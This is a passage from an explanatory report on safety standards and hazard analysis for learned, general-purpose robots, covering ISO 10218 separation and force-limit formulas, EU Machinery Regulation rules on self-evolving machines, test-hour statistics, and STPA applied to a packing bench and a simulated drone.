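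Since people rely on these functions, engineers rate how reliably they work. ISO 13849-1 uses five performance levels, from a (lowest) to e (highest). IEC 62061, a parallel electrical standard, uses safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 3. At performance level d, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour is between one in ten million and one in a million. At level b, it can be as high as one in 100,000.

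ISO 10218:2025 requires level d or SIL 2 for most industrial robots. Level b or SIL 1 is enough for a new group of small robots, called Class I, whose moving arm weighs at most 10 kg, pushes with at most 50 newtons (about the weight of a 5 kg bag) and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second.

Suppose 1,000 robots each run for 2,000 hours a year. Across the fleet, a given safety function would fail dangerously about twice a year at the worst rate level d permits, and about 20 times a year at the worst rate level b permits. Such a failure injures someone only if they need the protection before anyone notices the failure.

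These ratings apply only to the parts of the control system that carry out safety functions. The program that plans the arm's movements can be much less reliable, as long as a separate, rated function will stop the arm in time. A high rating also doesn't prove that the engineers chose the right function. Even a stop that works perfectly won't keep someone from slipping on spilled coffee, and ISO's draft notes that a performance level makes no sense for a slipping hazard.

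### Keeping the arm at a distance

The first of the two main protections for people near a moving arm is speed and separation monitoring. Sensors measure how far away people are, and the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach it. The 2025 edition includes a formula for the minimum distance between a person and any dangerous moving part:

*S* = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*₁ + *Z*₂

The table shows each term with invented but plausible numbers for the packing bench. The arm moves towards the packer at 1 metre per second, and takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake.

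| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *S*ₕ | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes | 0.64 m |
| *S*ᵣ | Distance the robot covers before it starts braking | 0.10 m |
| *S*ₛ | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.15 m |
| *C* | How far a hand or other body part can get into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 0.10 m |
| *Z*₁ | Uncertainty about the person's position | 0.05 m |
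| *Z*₂ | Uncertainty about the robot's position | Under 0.001 m |
| *S* | Minimum distance | About 1.04 m |

If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the formula uses 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. In this example, the person's movement accounts for more than half of the distance. The packer stands only about 0.7 metres away, so the robot would have to slow down or stop. At 0.25 metres per second, with a braking time of 0.1 seconds, it would need just over half a metre and could keep working.

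Manufacturers' settings can make the distance look short. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 metres for a UR10e, a common factory arm, before adding the intrusion distance and the uncertainty about the person's position. The calculation uses a speed of 5 metres per second, a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 5 centimetres. An arm that braked evenly from 5 metres per second to a stop in 0.1 seconds would travel 25 centimetres, which would raise the total to about 0.44 metres. The three settings therefore can't all describe the same stop from full speed.

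Factories often use a simpler version, in which a curtain of light beams surrounds the robot and the robot stops if anyone breaks a beam. ISO 13855 sets the distance from the curtain to the hazard as *S* = *KT* + *C*. *K* is 1,600 millimetres per second for a walking person, *T* is the total stopping time, and *C* depends on the smallest object the curtain can detect. With a stopping time of half a second and a curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres wide, the distance is 928 millimetres.

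This calculation is harder for a walking robot, which can approach the curtain from the inside. Its stopping time also depends on its balance and where it is in its stride, as *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out. The engineer therefore has to measure the worst-case stopping time and limit where the robot can go.

Better tracking can let people work closer to a robot. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that continuously calculate everywhere the person and the robot could reach, so the arm can keep moving with someone about 0.2 metres away. These methods require the person's position at all times, which may be difficult to get when a stack of parcels blocks the camera.

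### Limiting the force of contact

The second protection, power and force limiting, allows the arm to touch people but restricts how hard it can hit them. ISO set out the method in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and carried the force and pressure limits over unchanged into ISO 10218-2:2025, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. The maximum contact speed is:

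*v* = *F*/√(*μk*)

*F* is the largest force that the standard permits on a given part of the body, and *k* is the stiffness of that part, meaning the force needed to compress it by a given distance. The effective mass *μ* combines the mass of the body part, *m*ₕ, with the effective mass of the robot, *m*ᵣ: 1/*μ* = 1/*m*ₕ + 1/*m*ᵣ. *m*ᵣ is roughly the mass of whatever the robot is carrying plus half the mass of its moving parts.

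The formula comes from a simple collision model that treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, at which point it has absorbed an energy of ½*μv*². A spring of stiffness *k* exerting a force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*, and setting the two energies equal gives the speed limit.

Suppose the arm briefly hits the packer in the chest. ISO/TS 15066 assigns the chest a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, or 25,000 newtons per metre. The permitted force is 240 newtons if the contact covers one square centimetre. If the robot's moving parts weigh 24 kg and its gripper is empty, *m*ᵣ is 12 kg and *μ* is 9.2 kg. The speed limit is therefore 240/√(9.2 × 25,000), or 0.50 metres per second.

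If the same robot carried a 10 kg parcel, the limit would fall to about 0.40 metres per second. The controller therefore needs a rough estimate of the parcel's weight before moving it past a person.

The shape of whatever makes contact can matter far more. The standard limits pressure as well as total force, so the permitted force shrinks with the area of contact. If the edge of a blade touched a hundredth of a square centimetre of the packer's chest, the permitted force would be 2.4 newtons and the speed limit 5 millimetres per second. Staying within these limits might not prevent a cut, because they are based on measurements of pain, so it makes sense to cover the blade.

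The safe speed also depends on the robot's surroundings, because a hand resting on a table can't move away from a descending arm. For this case, *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) calculates speed limits of 0.26 metres per second for an arm from Universal Robots and 0.32 for a lighter one from KUKA, assuming a brief impact. If the arm keeps the hand pinned, the permitted force halves, and so do the speed limits.

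These limits rest on narrow pain data, which Zanella and colleagues trace partly to a University of Mainz study of 100 healthy adults. The study slowly increased pressure at 29 places on the body and measured when it began to hurt. For impacts shorter than half a second, the standard allows at least twice as much force, because people tolerate brief contact better. A limit based on the onset of pain should leave some margin before injury for a healthy packer, but perhaps less for a frail visitor.

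Treating flesh as a single spring is also a simplification. In collision tests on robots with padded covers, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) found that a version of the formula that included the padding generally predicted safe speeds better than the original. The 2025 edition requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures rather than rely on calculation alone. These limits slow robots down, so Hartmann and colleagues expect that keeping people at a distance will often suit faster work better.

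### Two ways to search for what could go wrong

Both protections deal with hazards already on the list. To find others, engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) or a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Part 1 of ISO 10218:2025 lists a review of the FMEA as one way to check a robot.

FMEA goes through the parts of a machine and asks how each could fail and what would happen next. HAZOP, which came from the chemical industry, starts with what the system is supposed to do. The team then applies a set of guide words to that intention: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse and other than. Here is one row from each method for the packing bench:

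| Method | Starting point | Prompt | What goes wrong | Possible cause | Possible harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Gripper's air supply | Failure mode: loss of pressure | The gripper drops the mug | Leaking hose | Hot coffee scalds the packer | Use a gripper that springs shut when it loses air |
| HAZOP | "Put the cutter in its holder" | Guide word: other than | The robot puts the cutter in the supply bin | The camera system mistakes the bin for the holder | The packer cuts a hand | Use a self-retracting blade; add a sensor to the holder |

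An FMEA team often scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three numbers. If the team gave the dropped mug 7, 3 and 4, its score would be 84. That number has meaning only in comparison with the scores of other failures, which helps the team decide what to fix first.

The other guide words suggest further problems with the cutter. With "no", the robot leaves it on the bench. With "part of", it puts the cutter in the holder without closing the blade, and with "as well as", it takes the packer's tape too. None of these requires a broken part, so an FMEA limited to hardware would probably miss them all. HAZOP does better here, but it needs a written intention to compare with what could happen. (A newer method, STPA, looks for unsafe control actions as well as failed components.)

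### A hazard table for the packing bench

Suppose the integrator fixes the task list. The robot will take the mug to a tray, the aerosol can to a rack, the cutter to a holder and the parcel to a shelf, always in that order. One packer works beside it and occasionally clears up dropped objects. A conventional analysis might then produce this table:

| Task | Hazard | Possible harm | Main control | Type of control |
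|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot reaches across the bench | Moving arm | Bruised wrist or trapped hand | Distance monitoring, with force limits as a backup | Safeguard |
| Robot moves the mug | Hot liquid | Scald, or a fall on a wet floor | Allow only mugs with locking lids at the bench | Design |
| Robot grips the aerosol can | Pressurised, flammable contents | Burns or injury from a burst can | Gripper that physically can't squeeze hard enough to damage the can | Design |
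| Robot moves the cutter | Sharp blade | Cut, either at once or later | Self-retracting cutter and a fixed holder | Design |
| Robot carries the parcel | Falling object or obstruction | Injured foot or a trip | Gripper that keeps its hold without power; shelf away from the walkway | Design |
| Packer picks up a dropped object | Unexpected restart | Crushed hand | Monitored standstill and a separate reset button | Safeguard |
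| Packer works beside the robot all day | Awkward posture and fast, repetitive work | Strained back or shoulder | Adjustable bench and a slower pace | Design |

The analysis finds every danger to people in the opening example, including the cutter that injures someone after the robot has left. It also finds the strain from working around the robot, because the draft of ISO 12100 lists posture and repetitive activity as hazards and the machine's work rate as a factor to consider. A soaked parcel is outside the standard's scope, but an integrator could easily add a row for it.

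The integrator can calculate a distance, a speed and a reliability level to control the hazard from a moving arm. But ISO 10218 has no comparable formula for how fast a packer can work beside a robot without hurting a shoulder, even though strain is the better-documented harm in robotic warehouses.

The table also depends on the fixed task list. If someone leaves an open bottle of drain cleaner on the bench, the lid rule for mugs won't apply, and a gripper suited to the aerosol can might squeeze the liquid out. The integrator could add a row for corrosive liquids and choose a control, but would have to do so before the robot picks up the bottle.

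## How far do current standards and laws cover a learned robot with open-ended tasks?

Current standards and laws deal fairly well with a robot's arms, brakes and protective stops. They offer much less help when a supervisor says "clear the bench", a learned policy decides how, and the bench holds a bottle of drain cleaner that nobody listed beforehand. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), comes closest to covering this case. From 20 January 2027, it requires machines with "self-evolving behaviour" to stay within a "defined task and movement space", but a robot sold to do whatever people ask may not have a defined task.

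### What the standard procedure takes for granted

The procedure in ISO 12100 assumes that an assessor can state what the robot is for, list its tasks and describe the objects it will handle. It also assumes that the controller will not change after engineers validate it, and that the robot is safe once it stops.

The European Union defines intended use as use that follows the manufacturer's instructions. The instructions for a welding arm can limit it to welding car doors inside a fence, but those for a general-purpose robot might say that it "helps with everyday work", which excludes almost nothing. If the instructions invite people to ask for anything, then carrying a pan of hot oil past a toddler is intended use, and the manufacturer should have assessed the risk.

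Part of the task list still applies, because people will clean the robot, charge it and clear its jams. But anyone who gives the robot a new instruction adds a task, usually without doing a risk assessment first. The policy also chooses its own intermediate steps. While clearing the bench, the robot might stand the full mug on top of the parcel, which nobody asked for or assessed.

ISO 10218 now requires the integrator to assess the workpieces, which is easy when the robot handles only car doors. It is harder in a warehouse, where the stock can change every week and robots such as Sereact's already pick products without prior training on them. An integrator can limit the weight and size of what the robot lifts, but those limits can't exclude drain cleaner and still allow shampoo in a similar bottle.

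When engineers change ordinary software, for example to alter how long a gripper waits, they can often show that nothing else has changed. Retraining changes the controller itself, and *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) argues that engineers can't analyse the effects in such detail, so they have to validate the whole system again each time. Some robots may also keep learning while they work. According to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of methods for this, robot standards offer no clear way to recertify these machines, and there is no agreed way to audit a change afterwards or to decide who is responsible if it hurts someone. As a partial remedy, the survey suggests keeping changes outside the network's weights, for example in separate code, where an auditor can find them more easily.

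A network that never changes can still behave in ways its engineers did not expect, because they validated its behaviour only in the situations they tried, and the next workbench may differ from those.

Whether stopping is safe also depends on the task. An arm that stops while moving a parcel is usually harmless, but one that stops while tilting a kettle leaves the water pouring.

### Counting the situations

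Nobody can check every case, as a rough count shows. Suppose a robot can perform 20 actions, such as lifting, wiping and pouring, on 500 kinds of object in 10 places, and that safety depends on eight yes-or-no facts, such as whether a person is within reach, whether the floor is wet and whether the object is open. Those facts combine in 2⁸ = 256 ways. The total is 20 × 500 × 10 × 256, or 25.6 million situations, which would take one robot about 49 years at a minute each.

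Safety can also depend on which objects are near each other, such as a full mug beside a laptop. If it depends on one other kind of object nearby, the total rises 499-fold to almost 12.8 billion, and the same testing would take over 24,000 years.

These numbers are invented, and most of the combinations are harmless or make no sense, such as pouring a parcel. But a tester who discarded 99.9% of them would still have nearly 13 million left. Grouping similar cases helps a great deal with a conventional machine, because an engineer can read the program and see which differences matter. Nobody can reliably read a large neural network that way, and two cases that look alike to a person may produce different movements.

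*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) describes a similar difficulty in testing whether humanoids keep their balance. The report, from a study group at the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, concludes that if nobody has tested a particular combination of task, robot, environment and inputs, any standard set of validation tests would have to be so broad that it would be barely feasible.

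### How much testing is enough?

A tester could instead let robots work under realistic conditions and count the dangerous failures. This doesn't require a complete list, but learning anything about rare failures takes a very long time.

The rule that bounds an injury rate at 3/*n* works here too, and it has a short derivation. Suppose dangerous failures happen at random, at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*^(−*λT*). After a test with no failures, the 95% upper bound on *λ* is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

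*e*^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *λ* = −ln(0.05)/*T* ≈ 3/*T*

The tester therefore needs about three million failure-free hours to show that the rate is below one per million hours. That is 342 years for one robot working non-stop, or 18 months for 1,000 robots working 2,000 hours a year each. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

One per million hours is also the worst rate that performance level d permits for a safety function. Engineers calculate the rate for a protective stop from the known failure rates of its sensors, relays and processors, giving credit for duplicate channels and self-checks, so they don't need to run it for three million hours. No comparable failure data exist for a neural network's choice of where to leave a knife.

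Testing is much better at exposing common mistakes. About 3,000 hours without a failure would show that the failure happens less than once per thousand hours, and testing would quickly expose a robot that misplaced a blade every week.

The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use and that the policy stays the same throughout. If a company retrains its robots every month, the hours logged with the old policy are weaker evidence about the new one. To collect three million hours within a month, at 2,000 hours a year per robot, the company would need 18,000 robots, roughly as many humanoids as are shipped worldwide in three months.

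### What a reliability rating covers

A performance level rates only a safety function, so it can't be used to predict whether the robot will put the box cutter in its holder. The protective stop would keep its rating even if the manufacturer replaced the policy with one that chose actions at random.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that engineers should assess every function for safety, because malfunctions outside the protective mechanisms can also be dangerous. At the bench, that would include choosing where to put things down. But when the robot drops the cutter into the supply bin, every sensor and motor may be working perfectly, leaving no broken component whose failure rate an engineer could look up.

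Prather and Keller make the same point about balance. Performance levels and safety integrity levels suit hardware that fails at random over time, but a robot with no fault can still fall over because the floor is slippery or someone bumps into it. They would rather measure how often a behaviour succeeds. They also want robot engineers to analyse hazards that arise without a malfunction, as the car industry already does.

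### Robots that fall when they stop

Engineers normally treat a fixed arm as safe once its brakes are on and its power is off, but a robot on two legs may fall over in that state. The average humanoid is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, according to an industry database that Prather and Keller cite.

If a humanoid of height *L* toppled like a rigid pole, its head would reach the floor at √(3*gL*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 1.63 metres, that is 6.9 metres per second. A real robot would probably buckle at the knees or break its fall, so it might land more slowly. By comparison, under the power-and-force calculation for the packing bench, an arm could touch the packer's chest at no more than 0.50 metres per second.

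At the packing bench, the minimum distance between the packer and the fast-moving arm was about 1.04 metres. A humanoid that cut its power at that distance could fall on the packer, so the engineer would have to add the robot's height when calculating the minimum distance.

Prather and Keller describe several responses to an emergency stop that are better than cutting power. The robot could curl up so that it endangers a smaller area. It could look around and lower itself into a clear space, if it had enough reserve power to finish the movement. It could also always position itself so that it would fall away from people if it collapsed. These responses are harder to validate than a power cut because most of them depend on sensing, planning and balance. They can also conflict with the usual rule that a stop must not create new hazards, for example if the robot throws out an arm to steady itself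 and hits someone.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is hard to apply to walking robots. It requires a machine to cut power to its motors after a normal stop, unless the machine monitors and maintains the stop with the power on. It also requires that a power failure not lead to a hazardous situation, which is hard for a biped to achieve. The regulation accepts that some of its objectives may not be achievable with current technology, in which case the manufacturer must come as close as possible. It therefore doesn't ban walking robots, but nobody has settled how close their manufacturers must come to meeting those objectives.

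### What standards engineers can say in reply

Standards engineers can address much of this problem without predicting what the policy will do, if separate, highly rated safety functions limit the robot. A speed limit of 0.25 metres per second holds whatever the policy does, and so do limits on force and on where the robot may go. The integrator can therefore control the danger from a moving arm for every instruction, including those nobody anticipated. Testing the policy could not realistically provide such broad assurance.

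The deployer can also limit the robot to a narrow task. A warehouse could let the robot move only sealed totes between marked shelves, then assess that application in the ordinary way. Robots such as Digit and Stretch already do narrow jobs like this. The deployer gives up some flexibility but may still get most of the economic benefit.

This reply is largely right about collisions, but it doesn't cover hazards the robot leaves behind. Suppose the robot moves at 0.25 metres per second, touches nobody, stays in its zone and gently lays the open cutter in the supply bin with the blade facing up. It has obeyed every limit, but twenty minutes later the packer reaches into the bin and is cut. A lower speed limit would only have delayed the cut by a few seconds. The limits also don't prevent the robot from leaving coffee on the floor or a parcel in the walkway.

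Restricting the robot to approved objects is also difficult, because something has to recognise the others. If people rely on a camera and a neural network to stop the robot picking up drain cleaner, object recognition becomes a safety function and needs its own reliability rating, so the three million hours apply again. A mechanical restriction avoids this problem. For example, a gripper that fits only the handles of a standard tote can't pick up a bottle, but it also can't clear a bench.

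### Exclusions and unfinished standards

The packing robot has a wheeled base, so it may not fall under ISO 10218-1:2025, the main standard for industrial robots. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the standard excludes applications that involve mobile platforms. It also excludes service robots that interact with the public, consumer products for the home, medical robots and equipment for lifting people, along with settings such as explosive atmospheres, extreme climates and places with special hygiene requirements. An engineer could still use its methods for the arm but would need other guidance for the rest of the robot.

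ISO is preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. It covers machines with any number of legs, wheels or arms. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, so it still had to go through a wider vote and probably more revision. Part 1 deals with the robot itself, and a planned Part 2 will deal with integrating it into a particular application, where most questions about tasks and objects arise.

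The draft's scope is narrow for a general-purpose machine. It applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, but most of the recent growth in humanoid shipments has come from public venues. It also excludes hazards from dangerous loads, such as acids and bases. Drain cleaner is usually an acid or a base, so the draft doesn't cover the hazard created when a humanoid picks up a bottle of it.

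The main standard for robots outside industry is ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers personal care robots. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper, cites a 2025 edition that applies to service robots in personal and professional settings. According to the paper, this edition emphasizes reliable sensors, managing uncertainty and checking decisions with more than one kind of sensor, which would be a useful step towards covering learned robots. The 2025 date is uncertain, though, because Prather and Keller, writing the same month, still describe ISO 13482 as a standard for personal care robots. They also note that its stability requirements don't address robots that balance themselves.

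| Standard | Robots it covers | What it leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | Industrial robot arms | Mobile platforms, public service, homes | Published |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Public places, homes, dangerous loads | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots; service robots in the revision | Tests for self-balancing robots | 2014 edition; revision cited as 2025 |

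According to Prather and Keller, engineers have no shared system for classifying humanoids by ability and risk, no standard tests of stability in changing surroundings, and too little guidance on how people and humanoids should interact. Until such standards exist, each manufacturer has to prove on its own that its robot is safe enough. For warehouses, the study group also asks for ergonomic guidance on repetitive handling, which fits the injury records better than another collision limit would. The group does not want to halt deployment in the meantime, because engineers need experience with real robots to write good standards.

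### What the EU asks of "self-evolving" machines

The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006, requires manufacturers to carry out a risk assessment much like the one in ISO 12100. Some of its general requirements are very broad. For example, errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and nothing the machine holds may fall. Read literally, these rules already forbid a robot from leaving a blade where someone will reach.

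Proving compliance is difficult. Manufacturers can usually rely on a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU recognises as a way to meet the law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French occupational-risk organisation, notes that no harmonised standard for AI is yet available under the Regulation. A manufacturer therefore has to make its own case that the robot's learned policy will put blades away properly.

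The European Union adds several requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy:

- The risk assessment must include hazards from the machine's intended evolution, if the manufacturer can foresee them at the time of sale.
- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
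- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Where relevant, the machine must tell operators what it is going to do and why, in a form they can understand.

The requirement about movement space is fairly easy to apply, because an engineer can draw a boundary and check it. The requirement for a defined task is harder to apply, as are the limits in ISO 12100. A task defined as "clearing benches" excludes very little, and a robot restricted to a fixed list of objects and places is no longer general-purpose. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) raises the same problem. Its basic definition of machinery refers to parts joined together "for a specific application", which it describes as the "well-defined operations" for which the product is designed.

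Designers of any machine, whether or not it learns, must reduce operators' fatigue and stress as far as possible, taking into account the principle of avoiding a work rate that the machine sets. This requirement is relevant to the strains recorded in robotic warehouses, but a designer can't control the quota that a warehouse manager adds later.

Software updates may not require a new assessment. A change to a machine after sale counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer didn't plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The hazard or risk must also call for certain physical or protective measures, such as guards that require changes to the safety controls. If an update makes the robot handle blades less safely, the remedy might be more training rather than a new guard, so the update might not count as a substantial modification.

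*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds a related problem in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act's procedures check a system at one point in time, but a system that keeps learning has no fixed behaviour to check. The Act exempts changes that the provider planned, and nobody has yet decided whether gradual, unpredictable drift within set bounds counts as planned.

### Is a frozen policy "self-evolving"?

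Many robots run a policy that stops learning before delivery, so it matters a lot whether the EU's term covers them. The Regulation doesn't define the term. Intertek (2025), a testing company that sells AI assurance services, argues that it does cover them. On this reading, the term applies to a machine that can respond to new patterns because of what it learned, regardless of when the learning ended.

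The recitals give this view some support. The European Union justifies stricter treatment of self-evolving systems by their dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and a frozen network is as opaque as one that is still learning. The recitals also exempt software that is incapable of learning and "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", but that phrase does not describe a neural network well.

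On the other hand, a frozen network arguably cannot learn once it is in the robot, and the duty to assess hazards from an "intended evolution" during the machine's life makes little sense if its behaviour never evolves. The ordinary meaning of the words supports this narrower reading, but the stated reasons for the rule support Intertek's. A cautious manufacturer would assume that the rule covers frozen networks, at least when they perform a safety function.

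The European Commission is writing a guide that could settle the matter in practice, although it won't be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission had released four chapters by 11 November 2026, and none dealt with AI safety functions. The editors had not yet fully agreed on that draft. The complete guide was due by the end of the year, but manufacturers may have to choose an interpretation before it appears.

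The Regulation requires an outside body to assess self-evolving machine-learning systems only when they ensure safety functions. In the packing robot, a network that spots the packer and triggers the stop would fall under this rule if frozen networks count as self-evolving. A network that decides where to put the cutter probably wouldn't, even on Intertek's reading. The duty to stay within a defined task isn't limited to systems that ensure safety functions, so the dispute over frozen networks affects the policy itself mainly through that duty.

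### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026. Without it, a machine with an AI safety component could have had to meet the full requirements of both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. The new law makes the Machinery Regulation the main framework for such machines. The Commission must add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers from the EU's legislators. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

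The additions will reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Incident reports could eventually fill some of the gaps in today's injury records. EUROGIP notes that lawmakers meant to reorganise manufacturers' duties without removing them, but that the practical effect depends on what the delegated acts contain. For up to 18 months after January 2027, manufacturers may have only the Machinery Regulation's general wording to work with.

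Even then, the new rules may not cover the policy that leaves blades in bins. Under the amended AI Act, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The European Union excludes systems meant solely for automation, convenience or better performance, and a policy for clearing benches looks like automation. A component can also count as a safety component if its malfunction endangers people, which might include a policy that mishandles knives. But the AI Act treats such a component as high-risk only if the product also needs an outside assessment, which under the Machinery Regulation depends largely on whether machine learning performs a safety function. The network that triggers the robot's safety stop will therefore probably face stricter rules than the network that chooses its actions.

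### The United States and China

The United States has no general federal counterpart to the EU's assessment of machinery before sale. Instead, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. This covers a robot's swinging arm, but a hazard that nobody anticipated may not count as "recognized".

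Prather and Keller found only one safety standard, R15.08-1, whose scope doesn't exclude robots with actively controlled balance. It is a voluntary American standard for industrial mobile robots, and it requires a robot to stay stable while travelling. But it covers only the danger that a load is too heavy or too far from the base, and a humanoid can also fall because it trips.

Prather and Keller describe a forthcoming Chinese standard, part of a national initiative, that would grade the "intelligence" of humanoid robots by several capabilities. A buyer could use the grade to judge how wide a range of tasks to expect from a robot, but a more capable robot may also handle more dangerous objects.

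## Can hazard analysis be adapted to learned robots?

The hazard table for the packing bench had no row for drain cleaner, and current standards give engineers no method for analysing hazards from objects that nobody has listed. To address this, some researchers look for dangerous commands instead of broken parts. Others disturb a trained policy in simulation to see what goes wrong, or have a language model analyse each instruction just before the robot acts on it. These methods can catch hazards that speed and force limits cannot, such as a blade left in a bin. But a person or a model still has to identify the hazard, and most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulations and written test cases.

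### How STPA works

While FMEA starts with parts that could fail, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with commands, because an accident can happen when every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software was supposed to shut off the descent engines on landing. Unfolding the legs produced false landing signals, which was normal for such legs, but the software's requirements didn't mention this, and the engines shut off 40 metres above the ground.

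An analyst works through five steps:

1. Name the losses and the system-level hazards. A loss is anything that the people involved find unacceptable, which can include damaged goods and missed deliveries as well as injuries. A system-level hazard is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation.
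3. List the unsafe control actions. For each command, the analyst asks whether it could lead to a system-level hazard if the controller doesn't give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or too short a time.
4. Trace the causes. The controller may have wrong information or a bad decision rule, or the equipment may fail to carry out a correct command.
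5. Turn each unsafe control action into a constraint that the design has to enforce.

ISO 12100 and STPA use the word "hazard" slightly differently. Under ISO 12100, the open blade is itself a hazard, whereas the system-level hazard in STPA would be "an open blade lies where someone may reach without seeing it", a condition designers can try to prevent.

The analyst assumes the worst case throughout, and lists an unsafe control action even if the robot has a protective stop, since the stop might not work or might not help.

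### Two unsafe commands at the packing bench

Suppose managers set goals for the warehouse, and scheduling software turns them into a pace for the packer and the robot. A supervisor tells the robot what to do, and the robot's policy controls the arm and gripper. Camera images go back to the policy, and counts of finished orders go back to the scheduling software.

The policy can command the gripper to open while it is holding the cutter. If the policy never gives this command, the packer may try to pull the cutter free. If it gives the command over the supply bin, the blade may end up facing a hand. If it gives the command a moment too early, the cutter may miss its holder and fall. The table covers the bin case in more detail, along with a command from the scheduling software.

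| | Robot's policy | Scheduling software |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control action | Opens the gripper over the supply bin while the cutter's blade is exposed | Raises the hourly target when packers are already working at the fastest pace that an ergonomic assessment found safe |
| System-level hazard | An open blade lies where someone may reach without seeing it | People work faster than their bodies can sustain |
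| Possible causes | The network mistakes the bin for the holder; the gripper hides the blade from the camera; every cutter in the demonstrations was closed | The software receives order counts but no reports of pain; it treats a target that people meet as a target it can raise |
| Constraint | The gripper must not release a cutter until a sensor confirms that the blade is covered | The software must not exceed the assessed pace, and must lower the target when packers report strain |

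The constraint on the gripper applies whether the supervisor asked the robot to clear the bench, sort the tools or tidy up before a visit. A separate program could enforce it without predicting what the policy will do, but would need to identify the object as a cutter and determine whether its blade is covered.

An FMEA would probably omit the command from the scheduling software because nothing has failed. STPA includes it because managers and their software are controllers too. The analysis also shows that packers have no way to change the target by reporting strain. Since strain is the better-documented harm in robotic warehouses, this finding may be STPA's most useful contribution there.

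Leveson and Thomas describe the four types of unsafe control action as "provably complete". That is reasonable, since a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the list of circumstances that make a command unsafe is not guaranteed to be complete. An analyst can consider all four types for a command to open the gripper and still overlook the possibility that the gripper is holding drain cleaner.

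The lists also grow quickly. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that explain them. If an analyst treated 20 robot actions on 500 kinds of object as separate commands, the same arithmetic would give 40,000 unsafe control actions and 160,000 scenarios. The analyst therefore has to write about well-chosen broad groups of objects, such as "anything with an exposed edge".

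### Disturbing a trained policy

STPA works best when an engineer can inspect a controller and see why it might give a command, which is difficult with a neural network. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) replaces much of this inspection with experiments on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

The analyst still begins by naming losses and system-level hazards, then splits the robot's mission into phases and tests the trained policy on each one. The tests make sensor readings noisy, late or partly blocked, make motors respond late or inaccurately, and change the surroundings, for example by adding wind, fog or moving obstacles. The analyst matches the failures to unsafe control actions, then either restricts where the robot may operate or changes its reward and training exercises. After retraining, the analyst repeats the tests.

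Senczyszyn and colleagues tried hazard analysis on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The drone had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 metres per second and leave the package within half a metre of its target. They trained a single policy for the whole mission over 20 million time steps, then divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The published results cover obstacle avoidance.

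| Wind speed | Flights that got past the tree |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The success rate was 90% with three trees close together and no wind. The drone's main problem in both harder tests was steering too weakly, although in wind it sometimes steered too strongly.

Even in calm air with a single tree, the drone came closer to the tree than the minimum permitted distance of 0.25 metres. Every flight in these conditions succeeded, so the success rate alone would not have shown the problem.

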